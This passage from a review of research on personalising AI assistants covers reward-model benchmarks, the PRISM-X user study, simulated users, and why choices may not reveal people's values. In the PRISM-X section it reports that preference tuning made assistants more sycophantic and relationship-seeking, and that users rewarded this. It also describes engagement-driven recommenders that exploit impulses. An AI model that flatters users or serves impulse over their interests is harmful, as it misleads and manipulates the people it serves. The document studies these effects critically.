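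The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 per cent, again by Gemini 3 Flash. The models received no information about the user in the main test, so this figure, like the item mean in the survey studies, shows how well a model can do using only general ideas of a good answer. For example, one user's criteria for a question about work included communicating with a supervisor, and a model can favour an answer that recommends this without knowing who asked. Ma and colleagues instead present the figure as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation. When Gemini also received the criteria, its accuracy rose to 98 or 99 per cent.

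Some of the 76 per cent may come from differences unrelated to the criteria. Human raters gave the preferred answers an average of 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. A simple classifier that counted only words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61 to 65 per cent of the time. But rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points, so style alone does not explain the results.

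Ma and colleagues then added a profile of ten relevant earlier posts by the user. This lowered the accuracy of ordinary reward models, which had been trained on questions and answers without such histories. A separate model, the planner, was trained on other users' data to turn a question and a profile into a list of likely criteria. With this list, the reward models usually regained their earlier accuracy and often exceeded it. But one can guess a good deal about what any asker wants from the question alone, and the comparison includes no planner given only the question, so it doesn't show how much the profile contributed.

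Training on profiles did not reliably solve the problem. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of reward model and tested each in the three subject areas. Adding the profile improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only five with a 3-billion-parameter one.

*PersonaFactor* (2026) also supports inferring what matters to a user from their history instead of relying only on the raw record. In its method, a language model explains why certain replies suited certain users and groups the explanations into 13 factors. For each new request, the method selects the relevant factors and adds them to the retrieved history. On four benchmarks, this worked better than the retrieved history alone.

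Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better writing, using six general reward models. They used each one to choose the best of 16 answers by a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant and, separately, to train that assistant by reinforcement learning. A larger language model then judged how well the answers met the users' criteria.

| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank when choosing the best of 16 | Rank when training the assistant |
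|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

For Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 for choosing among answers and 0.37 for training. Two earlier personalised test sets, drawn from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, reached between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer an assistant.

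Six models are too few to support that. If the rankings were random, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur about a third of the time and one of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Leaving out just one model, the smallest InternLM2, would raise the first correlation from 0.26 to 0.70, because it came last on the benchmark but second in both uses. Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy is precise because it rests on about a thousand pairs, but that doesn't tell us whether the relation would hold for other reward models.

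The training runs were also unstable. They had no penalty for moving away from the original assistant, and training with two of the six reward models made the assistant worse at meeting users' criteria. Using the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers improved the average with all six.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The data from the two studies are compatible, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Both studies found at most a weak relation between accuracy and the quality of the writing, in samples too small to measure it well. They also define quality differently. Rezk and colleagues measure how closely a text matches what the person wrote, while Ma and colleagues measure whether an answer meets the same criteria that determined which answer counted as preferred. The relation should be closer in Ma and colleagues' study, because its accuracy test and writing test apply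 the same standard.

Ma and colleagues also compared general reward models that, in the default set-up, know nothing about the user. Their result concerns whether a reward model with good general judgement leads to better answers, so it leaves open whether adding a person's history to the reward model improves the answers that person gets.

Pref-LaMP and Personalized RewardBench differ in their findings on raw histories because they gave the histories to different kinds of models. Pref-LaMP gave earlier examples to the assistant that wrote the title, and language models are good at continuing a pattern in their prompt. Personalized RewardBench gave the profiles to reward models that had never learned to use them.

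Seo and Lee (2026) report in *P-Check* that their personalised reward model, which generates a checklist for judging replies, improved both accuracy and personalised writing. This shows that the two can improve together, but not that accuracy is a good guide when choosing between methods, a claim Rezk and colleagues dispute.

### From browsing and buying to assistance

Companies hold much longer records of what people watch, buy and skip than of which replies they prefer, so it would be useful if a model of someone's taste in films or clothes could also guide an assistant. *POPI* (2025) states the assumption that makes reusing preferences possible, which is that they are fairly stable and do not depend on the next prompt. But a viewing log mainly shows which subjects interest a person. If Ana watches cooking videos, an assistant can guess that she would like a recipe, but not whether she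 wants it short or with every step explained.

None of the studies here isolates this kind of transfer. An experiment that did would adapt an assistant to each participant's real browsing or purchase log, then have that person compare its replies with those of an assistant adapted to someone else's log.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a more limited kind of transfer, from some types of text to others. Its reward model, which judges whether a text matches an author's style, was trained on news articles, emails and essays, then tested on blogs, interviews and chats. The test covers only three authors, and it measures the accuracy of the model's scores rather than anything an assistant wrote.

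Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, come closer. They gave 19 language models app records about clothing, food, housing and travel and asked them 300 everyday questions. The 150 users are synthetic, with 12 weeks of records each, modelled on anonymised logs from a commercial service. GPT-5.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how much relevant personal information they covered and how well they used it. The averages for three of the models were:

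| Information in the prompt | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini Flash | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full log | 3.83 | 3.90 | 1.81 |
| Only the relevant records | 4.07 | 4.02 | 2.41 |
| Records found by a search | 3.15 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Short facts extracted from the log | 2.97 | 2.90 | 1.87 |

Strong models could use shopping and travel records in an answer, and their scores fell more when a search missed relevant records than when they had to read the whole log. In a separate test on 58 questions, scores rose with each relevant record in the prompt. Kimi K2.6's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11 when a question called for records from several areas of life and it received those from only one.

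But these scores can't show that a log reveals what somebody wants from an assistant. A language model decided which records were relevant to each question and how they should affect the answer, and the scoring rules came from that analysis. An answer therefore scores well for using the expected records, even if a real user wouldn't have welcomed it. *LUNAR* also doesn't test predictions of the users' next purchases, so it can't show whether better predictions go with better answers.

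*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests both choice prediction and writing, using the same histories. Its 200 users are built from more than a million events in which people liked, viewed or skipped posts on Meta's social media. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's events from the pool, so no user is a real individual. GPT-5.5 then added personalities, messages, chatbot conversations and calendars.

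In the recommendation task, a model ranks 16 posts, and the correct one is a post that the user soon engaged with. The model scores 100 per cent if that post ranks first, 63 per cent if it ranks second, 39 per cent if it ranks fifth and zero if it ranks lower than fifth. A random order would average about 18 per cent. In the writing task, the model answers a question, and another language model judges whether the answer uses the user's preferences appropriately. In other tasks, the model acts for the user, for example by summarising an inbox.

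| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, written summary | GPT-5.5, searching the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts | 33.4% | 29.8% | 35.3% |
| Answering a question | 46.6% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| Replying to a friend's message | 68.8% | 69.2% | 75.3% |
| Summarising an inbox | 27.5% | 31.0% | 65.2% |

These figures do not isolate transfer either, because the histories mix browsing with chatbot conversations, and a good answer may not depend on the browsing at all. The judge looks for preferences that GPT-5.5 inferred from the logs, and no person confirmed them.

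A change that improves a model's answers can make it worse at predicting choices. Replacing the full history with a written summary raised GPT-5.5's score for answers by 11 points but lowered its score for ranking posts by almost four. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained seven points for answers and lost two for ranking. Jiang and colleagues explain that a summary preserves stable tastes but loses the skips, exact captions and timing that distinguish similar posts. A developer who chose whichever input better predicted the next click would have kept the full history, which produced worse answers.

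## Do people prefer an assistant trained on their own past choices?

People do prefer an assistant trained on their own past choices, but they like one trained on everyone's choices almost as much. The best evidence comes from PRISM-X, in which participants compared the two. Kirk and colleagues ran the experiment in September 2025 with 530 people from 52 countries who had first rated replies for PRISM about two years before. Earlier tests of P-DPO used AI models in place of users, and PReF's test with real volunteers did not include an assistant adapted to their average taste.

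### Four assistants, side by side

Each participant talked to four assistants without knowing which was which:

- The *generic* assistant was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- The *pooled* assistant was the same model after direct preference optimisation on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The *personal* assistant was the same model after P-DPO training on those choices, with a separate user embedding for each participant.
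- The *prompted* assistant was an untuned Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the participant's demographic details, in some cases with a profile that GPT-4o had written from their survey answers, conversations and ratings.

The experiment had four rounds. Three reused PRISM's kinds of subject (open, personally important and controversial), and one tested the assistants on a new subject, emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote one opening message, saw four replies and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four assistants for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

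| Assistant | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly payment compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

With four assistants, each would be the favourite 25 per cent of the time by chance. Both tuned assistants clearly beat the generic one, on the new subject as well as the old ones. The personal assistant's lead over the pooled one was much smaller. In the ratings, the lead was 1.46 points before rounding, which was statistically significant. For the first choice and the payment, it narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rankings after the full conversations showed no significant difference between the two. Kirk and colleagues estimate from these rankings that a participant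 would place the personal assistant above the pooled one 51 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 49 to 53 per cent.

Even the 1.46-point difference between the two tuned assistants may be too high. In 6.7 per cent of conversations, technical faults stopped an assistant from replying, and the pooled assistant had more of these faults than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered the rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these faults statistically, but Kirk and colleagues also report that the difference falls to 0.9 points without the affected conversations, 0.7 without the affected rounds, and 0.4 without any participant who encountered a fault. The first-choice percentages already exclude affected rounds.

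### Why pooled tuning did most of the work

The pooled assistant was trained on data from 1,500 people who want different things, and it had no information about who was asking. It still achieved three-quarters of the personal assistant's gain in ratings, which suggests that much of what participants liked was common to most of them.

The pooled assistant may also have learned some individual differences from the kinds of questions people asked, especially if participants asked about the same subjects in the same style as they had two years before. Its training data included their own earlier choices.

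Participants' impressions do not show how much personal information helped, since a reply can evidently feel personal because it is good. Participants also picked the reply that felt most personalised to them, which was also their favourite in 79 per cent of rounds. They picked the pooled assistant's reply as most personalised more often than the generic assistant's, and the prompted assistant's less often, although only the prompted assistant had a written description of them.

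PRISM-X also had no assistant that used another participant's embedding. P-DPO trains the shared model with a different objective from ordinary direct preference optimisation, so the personal and pooled assistants differed in training method as well as personalisation. The small gain could therefore have come from the training method, and a stranger's embedding might have worked equally well.

However, the experiment may have understated the benefits of personal tuning. Each person gave only a few dozen ratings, all of replies meant to stay under 50 words, so an embedding could learn little about how someone likes a long explanation or a piece of code. The base model was also small, and a larger one with a richer history might gain more from personal tuning. Sessions lasted 52 minutes on average, too short to show benefits that take weeks to appear.

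Participants reported that their wishes had changed little, which is some evidence that the age of the ratings was not another handicap. When Kirk and colleagues showed them the instructions they had each written for an AI in 2023, 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. Just under half made changes when invited to, and most of the changes were small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42 to 50 per cent of participants. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 per cent. However, seeing their old answers may have encouraged people to agree with them, and people whose general instructions stay the same may still choose differently between particular replies.

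The prompted assistant's low ratings were less expected, since commercial assistants usually personalise through the prompt. Its average rating was 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the added profile, compared with 65 for the personal assistant. The prompts also added 175 to 581 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, while the personal embedding took up the space of ten. But Kirk and colleagues had not optimised the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading commercial models.

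### Longer and more agreeable replies

Reply length explains some of these differences. Opening replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted assistant, 306 from the generic one and 355 from the tuned ones. The odds that a participant would choose a reply rose by 57% with each additional 100 characters.

These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of length alone. The tuned assistants' replies were 49 characters longer than the generic assistant's, which would multiply their odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled assistant and 1.46 for the personal one. The prompted assistant's replies were 44 characters shorter, which would multiply its odds by about 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the prompted assistant's disadvantage and most of the pooled assistant's advantage in first choices.

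The more careful statistical analysis gave similar results. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the prompted assistant was no longer significantly worse than the generic one in choices and rankings, and the pooled assistant's lead shrank considerably. The personal assistant stayed significantly ahead of the generic one on first choices, rankings and ratings. They take this as a sign that the embeddings captured more than a taste for longer text. But the personal assistant had also learned from everybody's choices, so its remaining lead over the generic assistant could include general improvements as well as personal ones.

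Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the assistants' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and specificity (concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes). All three rose with tuning, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations that scored high on them, even when the analysis controlled for length.

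| Trait | Increase with tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The last column shows the expected gain in ratings if each trait caused the ratings that went with it. Specificity would then contribute slightly more than the other two traits combined. The data can't establish causes, because a participant who enjoys a conversation may also draw warmer replies from the assistant. The increases compare both tuned assistants with both untuned ones, so they don't show that personal tuning encourages flattery more than pooled tuning does.

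This is the most worrying result in PRISM-X for the wider question of how to serve users. The training worked as intended in that people preferred the outcome, but part of what they preferred was agreement and flattery. Kirk and colleagues cite other experiments in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to act considerately towards others and relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. PRISM-X did not follow participants for long enough to detect such effects.

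### What simulated users get right and wrong

Since real participants are expensive, researchers often have a language model play them. To test this practice, Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, written instructions for an AI and description of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four assistants and then ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations with them before ranking them.

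The table shows Kendall's τ between these rankings and the ones the participants gave. As a benchmark, it also shows how well participants' ratings agreed with the rankings they gave in the same round.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Participant's favourite in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
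| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated users' estimates of the four assistants' popularity correlated with the real figures at 0.98 and 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to reach with only four assistants. The simulation that held its own conversations ranked all four correctly, but the one that read the real conversations wrongly ranked the pooled assistant above the personal one.

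The results for individuals were poor, and even the modest figures in the table overstate how well GPT-4o captured individual preferences. The win rates that Kirk and colleagues report for each pair of assistants imply that predicting the same ranking for every participant (personal, pooled, generic, prompted) would give an average τ of about 0.18. GPT-4o did worse than that after its own conversations and only slightly better after reading the real ones. The fixed ranking has the advantage of hindsight, as the item mean did in the survey studies, but it uses no information about any individual.

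Part of the problem was the order of the assistants. When GPT-4o had held its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant in its input best 45 per cent of the time and the last one 7 per cent. Real participants favoured one screen position only slightly, ranking the assistant there best 29 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so the bias cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted many individual rankings.

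The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. Users simulated by GPT-4o tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion, British immigration or the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users wrote in a polished style, repeated details from their profiles and agreed with the assistant far more than real people did. In real conversations, sycophancy from either side tended to make the other more sycophantic at the next turn. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message made the assistant slightly less sycophantic, so simulations could miss how flattery builds up.

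These findings affect several results described earlier. GPT-4o playing PRISM participants preferred P-DPO to a model with written profiles, and the PRISM-X participants also preferred personal tuning to prompting, so simulated users can be right about a large difference between methods. But the difference between personal and pooled tuning is small, and one of the two simulations got its direction wrong. A simulated user's approval is even weaker evidence that a reply suits a particular person. PRISM-X tested only a simple prompt with a 2024 model, and newer models or simulators trained on real behaviour may do better. Showing this would require checking their predictions against real people's judgements and comparing their accuracy with that of a single prediction used for everyone.

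### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

At the end, participants rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Kirk and colleagues call a method active if the user deliberately supplies the information and passive if the system collects or infers it. Active methods averaged 74 out of 100 and passive ones 53. The averages for the individual methods, calculated from the regression results, were:

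| Method | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of replies | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic details | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | Passive | 36 |

The passive group includes some very sensitive data, which widens the gap, but chat history still scored nine points below ratings of replies. Participants thought chat history would be almost as useful but would give them less control. So they liked personal tuning on ratings best in the experiment, and they also found it acceptable in principle. The participants had volunteered twice to rate AI replies, so other people might be less willing to do that work.

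### Five days with an assistant that remembers

A preference formed after a few minutes could fade or grow with longer use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept no information between sessions, the memory version received summaries of earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. Both personalised versions received this information in the prompt, so the study did not directly test tuning.

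Participants noticed the personalisation. On a seven-point scale of how personal the assistant seemed, the memory group scored 0.8 points above the control group and the survey group 0.9. But neither group found its assistant more useful, competent or likeable than the control group did, or felt closer to it. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days at much the same rate in every group. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated use had more influence than personalisation.

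This fits the small gain in PRISM-X but can't confirm it. This study's planned sample was large enough to reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but the 1.46-point gap between personal and pooled tuning in PRISM-X is only about 0.07 on a comparable scale. Small differences were also easier to see in PRISM-X, where each person compared all the assistants side by side, than in this study, where each person knew only one.

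After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to act on the advice than the control group, by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of seven. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a system seems to know them before any rapport exists. But in that session the memory version had no history to use, and it differed from the control version only in its instructions, which included guidance on how to personalise. Its gap from the control group was still nearly as large as the survey group's. The wording of the instructions is therefore a likelier cause, a possibility Akbulut and colleagues also raise. The gap narrowed over the following days, most clearly in the survey group.

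The number of personal details in people's messages also grew faster over the days in the memory group than in the control group, but the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. By the end, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group with asking human experts for advice. Most of these comparisons were exploratory, and with so many outcomes a few would differ by chance, so they need repeating. Participants also had to discuss assigned topics, and people who choose their own topics might use a memory differently.

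### When other people judge the result

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, looked for where prompting goes wrong by dividing the task into three steps: inferring facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new question, and writing the reply. Human annotators checked each step. The data include 550 conversations by 50 real users, taken mainly from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

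Models had trouble with the first two steps. The share of extracted facts that annotators judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher when Llama 3.3 70B worked from real conversations than from synthetic ones. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. Annotators considered about 20 per cent of the facts relevant to a given question, while the five language models tested considered 40 to 60 per cent relevant.

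For the third step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators compared each personalised reply with a generic one from the same model. They rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised replies as equal to or worse than the generic one. On average, personalisation slightly improved the replies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it made those of Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B worse. A complete system would also have to choose the relevant facts itself, so it would probably do worse than this test suggests.

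So even models newer and larger than those in PRISM-X gained little from personal facts in the prompt. The two studies also had similar findings about AI judges. Every language model in the test rated the personalised replies more highly than the annotators did, and even the best judge's scores correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. Several open models gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made no difference to the human ratings.

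But the annotators had to guess from a list of facts what each user would like, and their ratings correlated at only 0.33 with one another. A reply that seems no better to an annotator might still suit the user, or annoy them for reasons the annotator can't see. Zhang and colleagues accept that the user should ideally be the judge. In PRISM-X, users judged for themselves and liked the prompted assistant less than the generic one.

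## Why might a record of choices fail to reveal a person's values?

PRISM-X participants liked assistants partly for agreeing with them and flattering them. But their ratings don't show whether they would want a flattering assistant if they thought about it, or whether flattery serves anything they consider important in life.

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, contrast it with a *considered preference*, what the person would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. A value, such as independence, is more general than either. A model that starts from Ana's record has to infer what she would have chosen on reflection, and then which priority explains such choices across different situations.

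### The case for relying on choices

Economists have long treated choices as evidence of preferences, partly because choosing one thing means giving up others. Someone who spends an evening watching a documentary gives up whatever else they could have done, but they can say in a survey that they like documentaries without giving up anything. Records of choices also accumulate without anyone having to fill in a questionnaire.

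Self-reports also have faults. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Netflix built its prize around star ratings. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) write in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that the company later found behaviour more useful for its business and based its recommendations on engagement, and eventually on whether customers stayed.

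Choices reveal values best when people know what they want and say so. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, observe that many of the problems with recommenders are milder in search engines and online shops, where users express their intent more clearly, than in endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. The reward function R measures how much a person values each outcome. The planner p turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

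Suppose Ana always picks the reply with concrete steps over the vague one. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Concrete steps | She picks the reply she values most |
| Vagueness | She picks the reply she values least |
| Neither | She picks concrete steps by reflex |

The second explanation describes an anti-rational agent. For any planner p, one can define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Giving the reversed planner the reversed reward cancels the two changes:

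−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A rational Ana who wants concrete steps and an anti-rational Ana who wants vagueness therefore behave identically in every situation, so more observations can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in all circumstances, and the problem remains. Every possible reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. However an assistant then acts on Ana's behalf, at least one of these reward functions would make its shortfall from the best result at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

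Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices may not reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the rational one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The reflex explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little besides a description of the behaviour, which one could also derive from any of the other explanations.

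Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this argument is right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanations. But they present it as a conjecture, without a proof. Their other results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

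Ana's behaviour alone doesn't rule out the possibility that she is anti-rational. People rule it out because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model also includes one, that people are more likely to choose what they value more. This allows for random errors, but if Ana makes the same mistake every time, the model treats it as a preference.

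Milder versions of the problem matter more in practice. Suppose a model fitted to Ana's record scores angry political posts at 0.8 and ordinary posts at 0, so it predicts that she will pick an angry post over an ordinary one 69 per cent of the time. She may value angry posts at 0.8, or she may value them at −0.4 and feel an impulse to read them that adds 1.2 to the score. The predictions are the same in both cases, but a feed that served her values would show more angry posts in the first case and fewer in the second.

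### When impulse and reflection disagree

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform whose users have an impulsive self and a reflective self. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest would like more, while the guest hopes that the host will move the bowl.

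A user views items one after another. Each item has a probability p of triggering the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. Once that interest ends, further items bring no benefit. Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

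benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p·W / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those viewed only on impulse. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 items | 3.0 |
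| Harder to stop viewing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Much harder to stop viewing | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |

The first two changes each lengthen the session from five items to six, but one raises the benefit and the other lowers it. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p, the benefit falls to zero when sessions reach 7.5 items. Beyond that, the user stops visiting because the reflective self anticipates the wasted time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some heavy users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

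Content that appeals to impulse can be good for people in this model. If raising p to 0.55 also raised the value of each item from 1.5 to 2.05, the benefit would increase from 2.5 to 4.0. The effect depends on what else changes with p, and the platform can't observe that either.

Kleinberg and colleagues define the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. People could reasonably dispute this normative assumption, since someone who meant to work but spent an hour enjoying comedy videos did not necessarily choose badly.

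Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, extend the argument beyond self-control. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what a household eats and restocks it. It keeps milk in stock, but it also replaces small bags of Doritos with large ones, because its owner eats whatever is there. The pantry correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner wanted it to learn their preferences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not measure and that must be inferred from behaviour. They compare it to sonar, which needs physics to turn the timing of echoes into distances. More data about eating would improve the pantry's predictions without showing which purchases the owner regrets.

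Agan and colleagues audited Facebook and found that its feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the analysis accounted for the user's interest in the content. When asked, users said they valued posts by friends in their own group and friends outside it about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed had learned from habits that users did not endorse.

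Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to show how far accurate prediction can diverge from serving the user. Each day a program chose one of 1,000 videos for a simulated user. Five features of each video related to the user's preferences and five to tricks such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watched the whole video was

e^(−d² − t²)

where d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and t is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only d affected the benefit, which was 10 − 100d². For example, a video with d² = 0.05 and t² = 0.70 has a 47 per cent chance of keeping the user to the end and a benefit of +5. Another with d² = 0.12 and t² = 0.14 has a 77 per cent chance and a benefit of −2.

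In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a program that knew everything about the users and chose the video they were most likely to finish succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but the average benefit to users was −2.4. A program that chose the video closest to the user's preferences succeeded 46 per cent of the time, with an average benefit of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong built this conflict between finishing and benefit into the simulation, and their choice of break-even point determines whether users lose or gain. The result therefore illustrates the danger but does not measure how common it is.

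### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, ranked largely by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

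The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Participant feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author expresses hostility towards political opponents | – | +0.24 |
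| Participant feels more positive about political opponents | – | −0.17 |

Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than the chronological list at selecting tweets that people said they wanted, but it did worse for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preferences seem to diverge for political tweets. However, those experiments measured total time on the site, not time spent on political tweets, and the differences in stated preferences are small.

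Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed for each participant, made up of the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side.

People do not necessarily express more generous preferences when asked what they want. On Facebook, the bias towards friends of the same race or religion seemed to disappear when users thought about their answers. On Twitter, people still favoured their own political side when asked directly, which suggests that this preference is at least partly deliberate. But the simulated feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so participants may have seen few civil posts from their opponents.

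Quick answers about each of 20 tweets also fall somewhat short of considered preferences. Participants may have become tired, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Comparing two chatbot replies is probably more deliberate than scrolling through a feed, so impulse may distort preference pairs less. But the appeal of flattery in PRISM-X shows that deliberate ratings can be distorted too.

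### Missing options and missing knowledge

People can choose only from what they notice. Search engine users click more on results near the top of the page, even when better ones appear further down. People also tend to explore too little, so according to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, their past choices understate how much they would enjoy variety. A click can also be a sign of failure, as in an experiment Gorman and Armstrong describe in which people clicked more because they could not find the information they were looking for.

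Preference pairs are similarly limited, because a choice can show how much a person values something only if the two replies differ in that respect. If both replies protect Ana's privacy equally well, her choice doesn't show how much privacy matters to her, and thousands of such choices wouldn't either. Her choice is also uninformative about privacy if one reply exposes her data and she doesn't know it. She may pick that reply for its clear explanation, and a model that detects the exposure could wrongly infer that she cares little about privacy.

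Some values concern things that no individual choice can bring about. Lazar and colleagues give the example of a person who wants public debate to support democracy. The person can't express that wish through any single click, and may still click on posts that provoke outrage.

### One value, many acts

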